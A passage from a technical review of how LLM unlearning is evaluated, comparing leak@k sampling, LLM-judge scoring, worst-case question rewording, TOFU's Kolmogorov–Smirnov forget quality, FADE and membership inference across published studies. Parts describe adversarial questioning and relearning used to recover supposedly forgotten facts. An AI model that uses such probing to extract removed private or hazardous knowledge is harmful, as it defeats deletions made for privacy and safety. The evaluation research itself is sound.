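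BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two levels of one optimisation problem. LoUK is designed to train few parameters, and PMC repeatedly trains the model on its own preferred answers. NPO+ENT adds a penalty that Scholten and colleagues devised to make the model's answers less varied and so less likely to leak. The penalty reduced the spread of scores in their experiments, but here NPO+ENT leaked slightly more than plain NPO at every *k*.

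If the lowest score wins, the claim of a stable order holds up well. The only change is that LoUK, which leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO on a single answer, falls behind it at *k* = 128. This can happen when leaks are spread differently over the questions. For example, one model might leak 5% of the time on every question, while another always leaks on 5% of the questions and never on the rest. Both have a leak@1 of 0.05, but the first has a leak@32 of 0.81 and the second stays at 0.05. LoUK's steep rise suggests that it leaves a small chance of leaking on many questions.

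The order is much less stable if the goal is to match the retrained model. That model leaks on 17% of single answers and reaches 62% at *k* = 128, because repeated guesses at a genre or a birthplace eventually include the right one. Between *k* = 1 and *k* = 128, NPO drops from closest to the retrained model to third, while LoUK rises from fifth of the seven methods to closest. RULE-GradDiff, which has the lowest score throughout, is the furthest from the retrained model at both values of *k*.

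RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, has an advantage in this test on TOFU because its training uses the same questions and entailment test as the evaluation. In each round, it samples answers to the forget set's questions, uses the entailment test to identify leaks, and trains the model against them. A score near zero shows that the model has stopped giving those answers to those questions, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would respond to other questions.

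The MUSE results are a fairer test of RULE, because Reisizadeh and colleagues trained it on separate questions for this benchmark and checked that none appeared in the evaluation. Its lead was much smaller. On questions about the news articles, BLUR-NPO leaked less in a single answer, with a ROUGE-L recall of 0.12 against 0.15 for RULE. RULE leaked less from *k* = 2 onwards, and at *k* = 128 it scored 0.68 against 0.79 for BLUR-NPO.

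| Model (MUSE news) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| SimNPO | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| GradDiff | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| RULE-NPO | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

A large *k* also makes the methods harder to tell apart. GradDiff is clearly ahead of SimNPO at *k* = 8, but by *k* = 128 their scores are within 0.02 of each other and close to the original model's. Some of the leaks that appear only at large *k* are lucky guesses. For example, when asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666, the retrained model, which never read the article, gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples.

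On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues compared only RMU and NPO, using the biology questions. RMU's multiple-choice accuracy rose with *k*, while NPO's stayed at 26% at every setting. RMU's rise is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because random guessing among four options would be right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. Their test without answer options is more informative. An LLM judged that RMU's answers revealed more as *k* grew when both sampling settings were 1.0, but almost nothing more when both were 0.2.

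The NPO model leaked nothing in that test at any *k*, but its answers were mostly gibberish, as in Fan and colleagues' tests. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the RMU model and 12% for the original model.

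## Scoring by reworded questions and the meaning of answers

An evaluator who distrusts word overlap as a measure of forgetting can reword the question to test whether the model still gives the fact under a different prompt. The evaluator can also accept any reply that means the same as the true answer. Studies often make both changes at once and report a single score, so it takes some work to tell which change moved a method up or down a ranking.

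### Marking answers by meaning

An LLM judge reads the question, the true answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply reveals the fact. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and asks it for a yes or a no. A yes means the reply contains every key part of the true answer. A reply that refuses but still gives the key name also counts as a yes. The score is the percentage of yeses on the forget set, and a lower score means more forgetting.

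ROUGE-L penalises correct answers that change the word order and rewards wrong answers that copy the reference's template. Against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", the correct reply "Of France, Paris is the capital" gets a recall of 0.17, or 0.5 if capitals and punctuation are ignored, while "The capital of France is Marseille" gets 0.83. The judge marks the first reply as correct and the second as wrong.

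Singh and colleagues also checked the two scores against human judgement, using 360 replies to questions from LPF (Less Prominent Facts). This is their own set of 100 questions on five historical subjects, such as the Challenger disaster. Six people saw the question, the true answer, the reply and the judge's verdict, and said whether the verdict was right. All six agreed on 96.7% of the replies. The judge matched their assessments almost perfectly, while ROUGE-L separated right answers from wrong ones poorly at any cut-off.

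The design somewhat favors the judge, because the raters saw its verdict before giving their own and LPF's answers are single words or short phrases, which are easy to mark. Using a newer Gemini model as the judge, or rewording its instructions, changed the scores by at most one point, so the judge is at least consistent.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reports a smaller but better-designed audit with a less reassuring result. One person marked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores. The judge rates leakage from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counts as a leak. Its verdicts matched the person's on seven replies. Twice it counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak, and once it scored a reply that stated the fact outright at 0.190, just under the cut-off. Ten replies are too few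 to estimate an error rate, since the true agreement could be anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

Word-based scores can have larger errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, asked a TOFU model which language an invented author writes in. Before unlearning, it replied in a full sentence that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it replied "She mainly writes in English." ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability score from 0.98 to 0.06, although the fact was intact. Gradient ascent scored 0.00 on both, but its model had answered a different question by repeating the word "always". A low score can therefore come from a rephrased fact or from a broken model.

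English is an easy guess, so this one reply proves little. A judge's ratings of how closely answers resemble the original model's are stronger evidence, and they were considerably higher for the NPO model than for the retrained model. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so lowering one answer's probability raises others, and much of the gain goes to answers that were already likely, many of which are paraphrases. When they tracked these likely alternatives during training, the probabilities first rose under both gradient ascent and NPO. They later collapsed under gradient ascent, along with the rest of the model, but stayed high under NPO.

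Their own method also trains against the model's most confident alternative answers, and it got the best ratings from their judge. The improvement hardly shows on older metrics. With 20 authors to forget, the better of the method's two versions beat NPO by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a combined score of memorization and utility.

A judge that checks only whether a reply contains the fact will pass gibberish, as the entailment test does. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore have the judge rate naturalness as well. Singh and colleagues have it compare how the unlearned and original models reply to ordinary instructions.

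### Asking the same thing in several ways

In the worst-case rule that Singh and colleagues propose, three small language models reword each question in the forget set, producing nine rewordings for RWKU and fifteen for LPF. The evaluator puts each version to the unlearned model alone, and then again after three solved questions from the retain set, which encourage it to answer. A question counts as forgotten only if the judge says no to every reply. For *N* questions asked in *m* ways each,

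worst-case accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ max(*I*ᵢ₁, …, *I*ᵢₘ)

where *I*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the model gives the fact in reply to version *j* of question *i*, and 0 otherwise. The rule resembles leak@k, except that it varies the question instead of resampling the answer. Like leak@k, it can only rise as the number of tries grows.

The table gives their results for ten famous people from RWKU, as the percentage of facts that the model revealed. The same judge marked every reply.

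| Model | Fill-in-the-blank, asked once | Worst case | Direct questions, asked once | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 91.0 | 61.1 | 78.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.0 | 73.3 | 40.5 | 68.7 |
| NPO | 33.7 | 55.4 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
| DPO | 31.9 | 48.2 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.8 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 22.1 |

Every model's score rises, including the original's. On the fill-in-the-blank items, the original gains 32.6 points, more than any unlearned model, so a rise alone does not show that knowledge was badly hidden. On the direct questions, which are more informative, NPO gains 26 points against the original's 17.5, and GradDiff goes from revealing none of the facts to revealing more than a fifth. DPO gains least, perhaps because a trained refusal carries over to questions that look similar. In a separate test on LPF, RMU's score rose most, by 43 points, compared with 31 for the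 original.

When Singh and colleagues also included fill-in-the-blank versions and hints on LPF, only NPO's score changed, by one point.

### Which change reorders the methods

Singh and colleagues report that the ranking on RWKU changes when their judge replaces ROUGE. Their comparison adds two methods. Rejection tuning trains the model on refusals, much as IdkNLL does. JensUn, their own proposal, trains the model to answer "No idea" on the forget set while keeping its predictions on other data close to the original model's. The table shows results for the direct questions.

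| Method | ROUGE-L | Place | Judge, asked once | Judge, worst case | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 1 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 2 |
| JensUn | 1.8 | 2 | not given | 6.1 | 1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 3 | 28.2 | 42.0 | 3 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 4 | 24.4 | 50.4 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 5 | 40.5 | 68.7 | 5 |
| Rejection tuning | 46.3 | 6 | not given | 74.8 | 6 |

ROUGE-L ranks the methods in the order GradDiff, JensUn, DPO, NPO, gradient ascent, rejection tuning. The worst-case judge score swaps GradDiff and JensUn and leaves the other four in place. On the fill-in-the-blank items, the worst-case score gives the same order, with JensUn first, and ROUGE-L differs only in that DPO and NPO tie for third at 22.5.

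The judge cannot be why GradDiff lost first place, because GradDiff scores 0.0 with the judge when each question is asked once, which is the best possible score. It falls behind only when the rewordings are added. The judge does move NPO ahead of DPO when each question is asked once, but the rewordings reverse that order. The difference between those two methods is small, since the percentages are consistent with a set of 131 questions and the methods differ by five. In the worst case, JensUn and GradDiff differ by 21 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

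Gradient ascent's fifth place depends on tuning. At a little over twice the learning rate, its worst-case score on the direct questions was 2.3%, the lowest of any method, but it answered only 2% of the retain-set questions correctly. The designers of the score also proposed the winning method, JensUn. JensUn also wins on LPF, revealing none of the facts, compared with 6% for NPO and 19% for RMU. Its replies to ordinary instructions were about as good as RMU's and much better than NPO's.

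Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that how replies were scored made little difference. They took TOFU models that had unlearned ten authors, trained them further on harmless data, and measured how often the authors' full names reappeared in the replies. They scored the replies by searching for the exact name, by comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning), and by using GPT-4o as a judge. All three scores correlated above 0.99.

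The type of question explains much of the difference from the other studies. A full name has one correct form, so a judge will find few correct answers that a word search would miss. An answer about an author's motives or style can be worded in dozens of ways.

The other reason is that the correlation compares stages of further training, during which recovery climbs from nothing to almost everything, rather than competing methods. With one of the two sets of training data, the names never came back, so both the word search and the judge gave zero throughout. With the other, the judge found between one and three more recovered names out of ten than the word search did at every stage listed, a gap that a correlation barely reflects.

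Two metrics can also correlate highly and still pick different winners. Across the six methods in the RWKU table, ROUGE-L and the worst-case judge score correlate at 0.97, yet they put different methods first. Gupta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between their judge and ROUGE-L over 1,280 replies, but the judge rated 27 of those replies as clear leaks even though they overlapped little with the reference. For names, dates and other answers with a single form, a word search takes less computation and is about as good. The judge is worth the extra computation when answers are sentences or methods have close scores.

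### Lucky guesses

The main objection to worst-case scoring is that it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model that never learned a fact has a 10% chance of guessing it each time it is asked. Over ten independent rewordings, the chance that it guesses correctly at least once, and so is scored as knowing the fact, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For a yes-or-no question, where each guess is right half the time, the chance is 99.9%. TOFU contains such questions, for instance whether an author's books exist in other languages, and Singh and colleagues left them out of LPF partly for this reason.

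Real rewordings are far from independent. In one LPF run, the original model revealed 71% of the facts over the plain rewordings and 72% over the versions preceded by solved questions. If the two groups were independent, together they would have revealed 92% of the facts (1 − 0.29 × 0.28 = 0.92), but the measured figure was 76%. For RMU, the same calculation predicts 28%, and the measured figure was 19%. A model usually either reveals a fact under many wordings or misses it under nearly all of them, so the 65% in that example is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

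Evaluators can correct for lucky answers by running the same reworded questions on a model that never learned the facts. If that model scores *b* and the unlearned one scores *a*, the share of facts the unlearned model answers correctly without luck is roughly (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), the same correction used for guessing on multiple-choice tests. With a baseline of 65%, the estimate for an unlearned model that scores 75% is only 29%, so it has forgotten more than its raw score suggests.

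The baseline matters more for some questions than for others. Yoon and colleagues tested a retrained model on their full-name questions, and it got none right before or after further training, because a name like "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" is almost impossible to guess from a date and a city. On TOFU's full range of questions, the retrained model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested leaked on 17% of single answers. A raw worst-case score is therefore barely inflated for names but can be badly inflated for genres or birthplaces.

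RWKU and LPF come with no retrained model. Singh and colleagues rely instead on LPF's questions being hard to guess, which is reasonable for a question like how many seconds Challenger flew before it broke apart. For other question sets, an evaluator could write questions of the same form about invented people and count how often the model gives the invented answers.

Lucky guesses also bias the ranking towards methods that make a model refuse. A model that was never trained on a fact will often guess, and over twenty tries some of its guesses will be right. A model that says "No idea" every time is never right, so JensUn can reach 0% where a truly ignorant model might not, which would be over-unlearning. A perfect score also doesn't prove that the facts are gone. When Singh and colleagues trained the JensUn model further on unrelated facts, its worst-case accuracy on LPF rose from 0% to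 27%. With ten times as many unlearning steps, accuracy after the further training was 8%.

### Beyond the benchmark's own questions

Gupta and colleagues tested how often models that score well on TOFU's standard questions still leak forgotten information to a determined user. They used each of four methods to remove two invented authors from a model with three billion parameters. They then asked each unlearned model the 40 forget-set questions in eight adversarial forms, revising the attempts that failed. The table shows the leak rates alongside TOFU forget quality, the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one.

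| Model | TOFU forget quality | Average leak rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| Original | not given | 87.5 |

RMU comes last on both scores. First place changes from SimNPO to NPO, but the top three methods' leak rates are within 2.5 points of one another, which is too close to rank them with only 320 replies each. The leak rates themselves matter more than the ranking, because three methods with almost the highest possible forget quality leaked nearly as often as the model that had unlearned nothing. A Microsoft Research post about the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

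The study has no leak rate for a retrained model, so we can't tell how much of the 73% to 75% is knowledge. Repeated attempts and a cut-off of 0.2 both allow lucky or partly right answers to count. The comparison with the original model shows that unlearning achieved little against this kind of questioning, but we can't measure the exact effect without the retrained model's leak rate.

Plain translations of the same questions into seven languages gave a leak rate of only 2.95%. That seems to contradict Doshi and Stickland, who raised accuracy on WMDP by translating questions, but the scoring may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues scored the translations with a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 instead of the judge. If they compared the replies with the English reference answers, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with its reference. The leak rate was 10% for German and zero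 for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which fits this explanation.

Reworded and translated questions still test facts that the forget set states. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) test what else a model learned from the same text. They train a copy of the model on the forget set, generate new sentences, and keep those that the training made more probable but that lie far from the forget set in the model's internal representation. They argue that if unlearning removed everything the text taught, a forgetting metric should give these surrogate texts about the same score as the forget set.

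They compared the scores across three models, three forget sets, two methods (NPO and RMU) and seven metrics, including plain likelihood and several forms of membership inference, for a total of 126 comparisons. The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 77 of them, or 61.1%. The surrogates looked less forgotten in 68 of the 77 and more forgotten in the other nine, eight of which came from one metric that adjusts for how well a text compresses. Differences this large appeared in 38 of the 42 comparisons for a fantasy novel, 22 of the 42 for WMDP's biology texts and 17 of the 42 for a collection of toxic comments.

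Jia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unreliable. But the same seven formulas detected the difference when applied to the surrogate texts, which suggests that the choice of test text is as much at fault as the formulas. The unlearning methods could also be at fault, if they suppress exact sentences and little else. Jia and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that a metric for copyright or safety should report the worst case over the forget set and related text together.

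Their surrogates are also extreme by design. When they required less distance from the forget set, the differences shrank, in some cases almost to nothing. The experiment also has no retrained model for comparison. A model trained on the other eleven fantasy novels but not the twelfth would still assign high probability to many sentences in the twelfth's style, so a high score on a surrogate may be what a model with no knowledge of the book would get. An author who wants the characters and plot removed still has reason to test on such sentences, but a privacy deletion is supposed to leave whatever the model could have learned elsewhere.

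## Comparing the model statistically with a retrained one

TOFU forget quality depends entirely on comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. Maini and colleagues introduced the metric with the TOFU benchmark, and it was still in use in late 2026. For example, *TULIP* (2026) uses it and proposes a method that picks which layers to change for each input.

### From the truth ratio to a p-value

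The calculation starts with the truth ratio, which compares how probable a model finds wrong answers and the right one. GPT-4 paraphrased the true answer to each question and wrote five false versions in the same template. For Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase gives her genre as historical fiction and a false version gives it as romance. For a question *q*,

*R* = [average over the false answers of P(false answer|*q*)^(1/length)] / P(paraphrased true answer|*q*)^(1/length)

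where length is the number of tokens in the answer. If the paraphrase scores 0.6 and the false answers average 0.15, *R* is 0.25 and the model clearly favours the truth. An *R* of 1 means no preference, and a higher value means that the model favours the false answers.

Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. They use a ratio because two models retrained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer, although neither was trained on it.

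The evaluator computes *R* for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. For each model, a cumulative curve shows the share of questions whose *R* lies below any given value. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between the curves, *D*, and converts it into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU forget quality is this p-value, and a high value counts as good forgetting.

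Maini and colleagues rejected tests that compare only means or medians, since two models can have the same average ratio but very different spreads. But their test does not account for which question each ratio belongs to. If an unlearned model remembers ten facts and the retrained model happens to favour the truth on ten other questions, the two models' ratios can still have the same distribution.

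Published tables also use the name "truth ratio" for other quantities. To measure knowledge, Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the true paraphrase by the sum of the probabilities of the true and false answers. This equals 1/(1 + *R*) if the false answers are averaged in the same way. It separated models with and without the knowledge better than any other metric they tested. They describe TOFU's version as the smaller of *R* and 1/*R*, which falls when a model strongly favors either the true or the false answers.

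| Model's preference | *R* | Knowledge version, 1/(1 + *R*) | Smaller of *R* and 1/*R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for the truth | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Strongly against the truth | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A higher number means less retained knowledge in the first version and more in the second. The last version gives the same value to a model that retains the answer and one that avoids it.

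### The same gap with more questions

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the formula that turns the gap into a p-value. When both models answer the same *n* questions, it simplifies to

p = 2(e^(−*nD*²) − e^(−4*nD*²) + e^(−9*nD*²) − …)

Suppose the largest gap between the curves, *D*, is 0.15. With the 40 questions of TOFU's 1% forget set, *nD*² is 0.9 and p is 2(0.407 − 0.027 + …), or about 0.76. With the 400 questions of the 10% set, *nD*² is 9 and p is about 0.0002. The first result looks like near-perfect forgetting and the second like clear failure, although the gap is the same.

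| Questions | Where the number arises | p-value for a gap of 0.15 | Smallest gap with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A forget set of contract facts in *TULIP* | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 40 | TOFU, 1% | 0.76 | 0.325 |
| 200 | TOFU, 5% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 400 | TOFU, 10% | 0.0002 | 0.0975 |

Published results show the same effect. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) present GUARD-IT, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and rotates its activations when a question resembles the forget set. For comparison, they tested a version that only adds an instruction to refuse. For a known number of questions, each p-value corresponds to one gap, so the published scores give the gaps. The table lists them for their one-billion-parameter model and for the Llama-2-7B model that Maini and colleagues had fine-tuned on all the authors,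 before any unlearning.

| Model | Questions | p-value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-IT | 40 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| GUARD-IT | 200 | 0.0014 | 0.19 |
| Instruction to refuse | 40 | 0.0030 | 0.40 |
| Instruction to refuse | 200 | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.39 |
| No unlearning | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.45 |
| No unlearning | 400 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.33 |

The refusing model is about as far from the retrained one on 200 questions as on 40, but its p-value is roughly 50 billion times smaller on the 200. The model with no unlearning is closer to its reference on the larger set but still scores far lower there. TOFU forget quality therefore can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes, and an average over the three sizes means little.

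The refusing model scores poorly for a different reason. The instruction changes what the model writes but barely changes the probability it assigns to the true answer, and the truth ratio depends only on such probabilities.

### Reading a high or a low p-value

A p-value of 0.77 means that a gap this large would be unremarkable if the two models were equivalent, not that there is a 77% chance they are. With 40 questions, even a gap of 0.30 passes the usual 0.05 threshold, so a pass on the 1% set is weak evidence of equivalence. The test also assumes two independent samples, but here both models answer the same questions. Question difficulty affects both curves alike, which tends to keep the gap small and the p-value high.

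Small forget sets also make rankings fragile. With 40 questions, the gap can only be a multiple of 1/40, and gaps of four, five and six fortieths give p-values of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.77. Gupta and colleagues found that models with nearly perfect forget quality leaked on about three-quarters of questions. In the same comparison, NPO scored 0.919 and RMU 0.765. These scores are one step apart, so one question falling on the other side of a threshold could have erased the difference.

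Retrained models also differ from one another. Maini and colleagues compared models trained without 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, using the questions that neither model in a pair had seen. Two pairs shared 40 questions and had p-values of 0.99 and 0.77, which correspond to gaps of 0.10 and 0.15. The third pair shared 200 questions and had a gap of 0.06. GUARD-IT's gap of 0.15 on 40 questions is therefore within the range for retrained models, while its gap of 0.19 on 200 questions is about three times that of the retrained pair. The retrained pairs use a different base model, so this comparison is rough, but it is more informative than the p-values.

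A low p-value doesn't prove that forgetting failed, either. The Llama-2-7B base model had never seen any of the invented authors, yet its p-values were 0.165 on 40 questions, 0.03 on 200 and 0.003 on 400. Two of these fall below 0.05, although Maini and colleagues count the model as indistinguishable from the retrained ones. The low p-values probably arose because the base model had not seen the retain set either, so it had not learned how answers in this benchmark are worded.

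Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, object to this kind of test in general because a sufficiently sensitive one will detect harmless differences that unlearning introduces. They cite a theoretical result that gradient-based methods cannot match a retrained model exactly unless they account for how the original model was trained. They propose testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. This avoids failing a model for a trivial difference, but it is less strict, because a model just past the halfway point between the two would pass while keeping much of the knowledge it was meant to forget.

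A broken model can also score well on this test. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers, which can give it truth ratios like the retrained model's. In their experiments, gradient ascent reached high forget quality on the 5% set while the model's utility collapsed. Not every broken model scores well, since one with random weights got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on 400 questions. Maini and colleagues recommend reading the score together with utility, which identifies a model that has broken down everywhere but not one that breaks down only on the forget set.

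### When the reference answer changes

The score also depends on six fixed sentences per question. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing one of them. They used gradient ascent to unlearn two TOFU authors from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible score.

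Unlearning raised the score from −20.73 to −5.03. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased true answers with the original ones, the score of the same unlearned model fell to −31.05. The model still gave the original answers high probability and could write them out. When asked about the parents of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, it repeated word for word the original answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

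This example shows that the score can rise a lot without any visible forgetting. The model still clearly fails the test by TOFU's own threshold, because a log score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001. The example therefore doesn't show that a model can pass the test and still recite its training data.

The figure of −31.05 is also hard to explain. With 40 questions, the lowest possible p-value is about 10^(−22.7), which the test gives when the two curves don't overlap at all. Cho and colleagues don't say how they got below that limit. The direction of the change is better supported than its size, since their plots of individual answers show the same contrast between the original wording and the paraphrases.

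The original answers suit a complaint about copied text, while paraphrases better test whether the model knows the fact.

### FADE

Cho and colleagues' alternative removes the fixed answers. FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence) has each model write its own answers and measures how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = E_retrained[log(*p*ᵣ(*x*)/*p*ᵤ(*x*))] + E_unlearned[log(*p*ᵤ(*x*)/*p*ᵣ(*x*))]

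Here *p*ᵣ and *p*ᵤ are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to an answer *x*. The first average is over answers sampled from the retrained model, and the second is over answers sampled from the unlearned one. Cho and colleagues draw 100 answers per question without restricting the choice of tokens. FADE is zero when the two models behave identically and has no upper limit. Because retraining is random, Cho and colleagues also compute FADE between models retrained with three different seeds and use the result as the lowest value an unlearning method could be expected to reach.

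The methods tested were gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, DPO and IHL, which lowers the probability of the true token relative to its closest competitor. None came close to the baseline on any of TOFU's three forget sets. NPO and DPO often levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further away as unlearning went on. Many models ended up further from the retrained model than they had been before unlearning.

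One question from the 10% set about the profession of an invented author's father shows why. The middle column gives the negative log-probability of "a professional videographer", the retrained model's most likely guess. A higher number means the model assigns the guess a lower probability.

| Model | Negative log-probability of the guess | What the model tends to write |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.2 | A plausible profession |
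| Retrained, two other seeds | 2.8 and 6.4 | Similar guesses |
| DPO | 14.4 | A refusal, or "civil engineer" |
| NPO | 25.1 | Long, rambling text |
| IHL | 181.6 | "the" over and over |
| GradDiff | 1,520 | "and" or "narratives" over and over |
| Gradient ascent | 1,856 | "narratives" over and over |

The clearest example is IHL, which answered this forget-set question by repeating one word even though it had good utility and nearly the best possible TOFU forget quality on this forget set. Those two standard scores alone would have made it a winner.

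FADE detects that failure, but it doesn't measure knowledge. Like the retrained model, the original writes fluent answers in the benchmark's style, and the two may differ mainly in whether the facts are right. An unlearned model that refuses every question leaks nothing, but the retrained model finds its refusals very improbable. FADE can therefore give the original model a better score than the one that refuses. That ranking may be defensible for deleting private data, but not for removing hazardous knowledge.

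The size of a FADE score is also difficult to interpret. A score ten times higher doesn't mean that a model has retained ten times as much. The logarithms have no upper limit and add up over all the tokens in an answer, so a few long or very improbable answers can dominate the average.

### Noise from the original training run

Most comparisons apply every unlearning method to the same trained model, so they don't show how results vary with the training seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) examine this variation in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*. A training seed fixes the random choices made while training the original model, such as the order of the data. An unlearning seed does the same for the unlearning run.

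If an experimenter trains *I* models and unlearns from each one *J* times, the variance of the average score is

(1/*I*) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/*J*)

where the two σ² terms are the variances due to training and to unlearning. Repeating the unlearning reduces only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 from training and 0.1 from unlearning. Ten unlearning runs from one trained model leave the average with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Five trained models with one run each bring it down to 0.10, with half as many unlearning runs.

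The main evidence comes from image classifiers, for which Lanyon and colleagues used 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds each. Training seeds usually accounted for more of the variation than unlearning seeds, though the amount differed greatly between methods.

Their language-model experiment is much smaller. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU with five training seeds, then unlearned the 1% forget set once from each model using the methods in OpenUnlearning. For gradient ascent and some other methods, utility and TOFU forget quality spanned nearly the whole range of possible outcomes across seeds. A ranking based on one gradient ascent run is therefore close to arbitrary.

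For the other methods, the study doesn't show whether the differences exceed seed noise. Lanyon and colleagues plot the individual results but don't test the differences, and five runs per method are enough to detect only large ones. Some of the spread probably comes from the score itself, since a change of one fortieth in the gap can move the score from 0.92 to 0.77. Until someone repeats the comparison with more seeds, a small lead in TOFU forget quality on the 1% set is not good evidence that one method is better.

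More seeds would be affordable at this scale. Training one of these models took about ten minutes.

### What the retrained model makes visible

TOFU forget quality and FADE both require a retrained model, and each new base model needs its own, even on small benchmarks. To test GUARD-IT on the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, Turani and colleagues first had to fine-tune versions with and without the forget set, because TOFU provided neither. A company that could afford to retrain its commercial model without the forget set could release that version instead. These scores are therefore useful for testing methods in advance, but they can't be used to certify an individual deletion from a large model.

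Comparing a method with a retrained model can reveal when it has removed too much knowledge. Dorna and colleagues combine four memorization metrics into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means less remaining knowledge. GradDiff scored 0.97 and the retrained model only 0.31, which indicates that GradDiff over-unlearned. Without the retrained model's score, 0.97 would look like an excellent result.

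TOFU forget quality alone doesn't show the direction of an error. A model that still knows the answers and one that avoids them can have the same gap and the same p-value. The two curves show the direction, because an unlearned model that still favours the truth too much has mostly lower truth ratios than the retrained model, and one that has over-unlearned has mostly higher ones. Reporting the signed gap and the number of questions, next to the gap between two retrained models, would make the score much easier to interpret without extra unlearning runs.

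## Scoring by membership inference

Membership inference tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Deleting data for privacy is meant to prevent this. As a forgetting metric, membership inference measures how easily someone could tell the forget set from similar text the model was not trained on.

### From losses to an AUC

The evaluator first scores how familiar each example in both groups is to the model. Four scores are common. In the table, *p*ₜ is the probability that the model assigns to token *t* of the text, given the true preceding tokens.

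| Score | Calculation | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| LOSS | Average of −log *p*ₜ over all tokens | Nothing |
| ZLib | LOSS divided by the size of the text after compression with the zlib program | Repetitive text, which any model finds easy |
| Min-K | Average of −log *p*ₜ over the least probable *K*% of tokens only | Common words, which are easy whether or not the model saw the text |
| Min-K++ | Like Min-K, but with each log *p*ₜ first standardised against the log-probabilities of all possible tokens at that position | Positions where the next token is hard to predict in any text |

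A low loss suggests that the model trained on the text. The AUC is the chance that a random forget-set example has a lower loss than a random unseen one. Suppose two forget-set texts have losses of 1.0 and 2.0, and two unseen texts have losses of 1.5 and 3.0. The forget-set text has the lower loss in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than guessing.

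### When 0.5 is the wrong target

An AUC of 0.5 is the right target only if the unseen examples come from the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains plain news reports and the unseen set contains technical ones, a model trained on neither will predict the plain reports better, and its AUC might be 0.60. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.50 would then look perfect even though it had over-unlearned.

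MUSE's news articles come close to meeting this condition, because Lee and colleagues divided them at random into forget, retain and unseen sets. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47. TOFU had no unseen authors to compare with, so Dorna and colleagues generated some with the GPT-4 version and prompts used for the original benchmark. For a famous series of novels, matching text that the model has never seen may not exist.

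MUSE therefore uses the retrained model's AUC as the target instead of 0.5. Its score is

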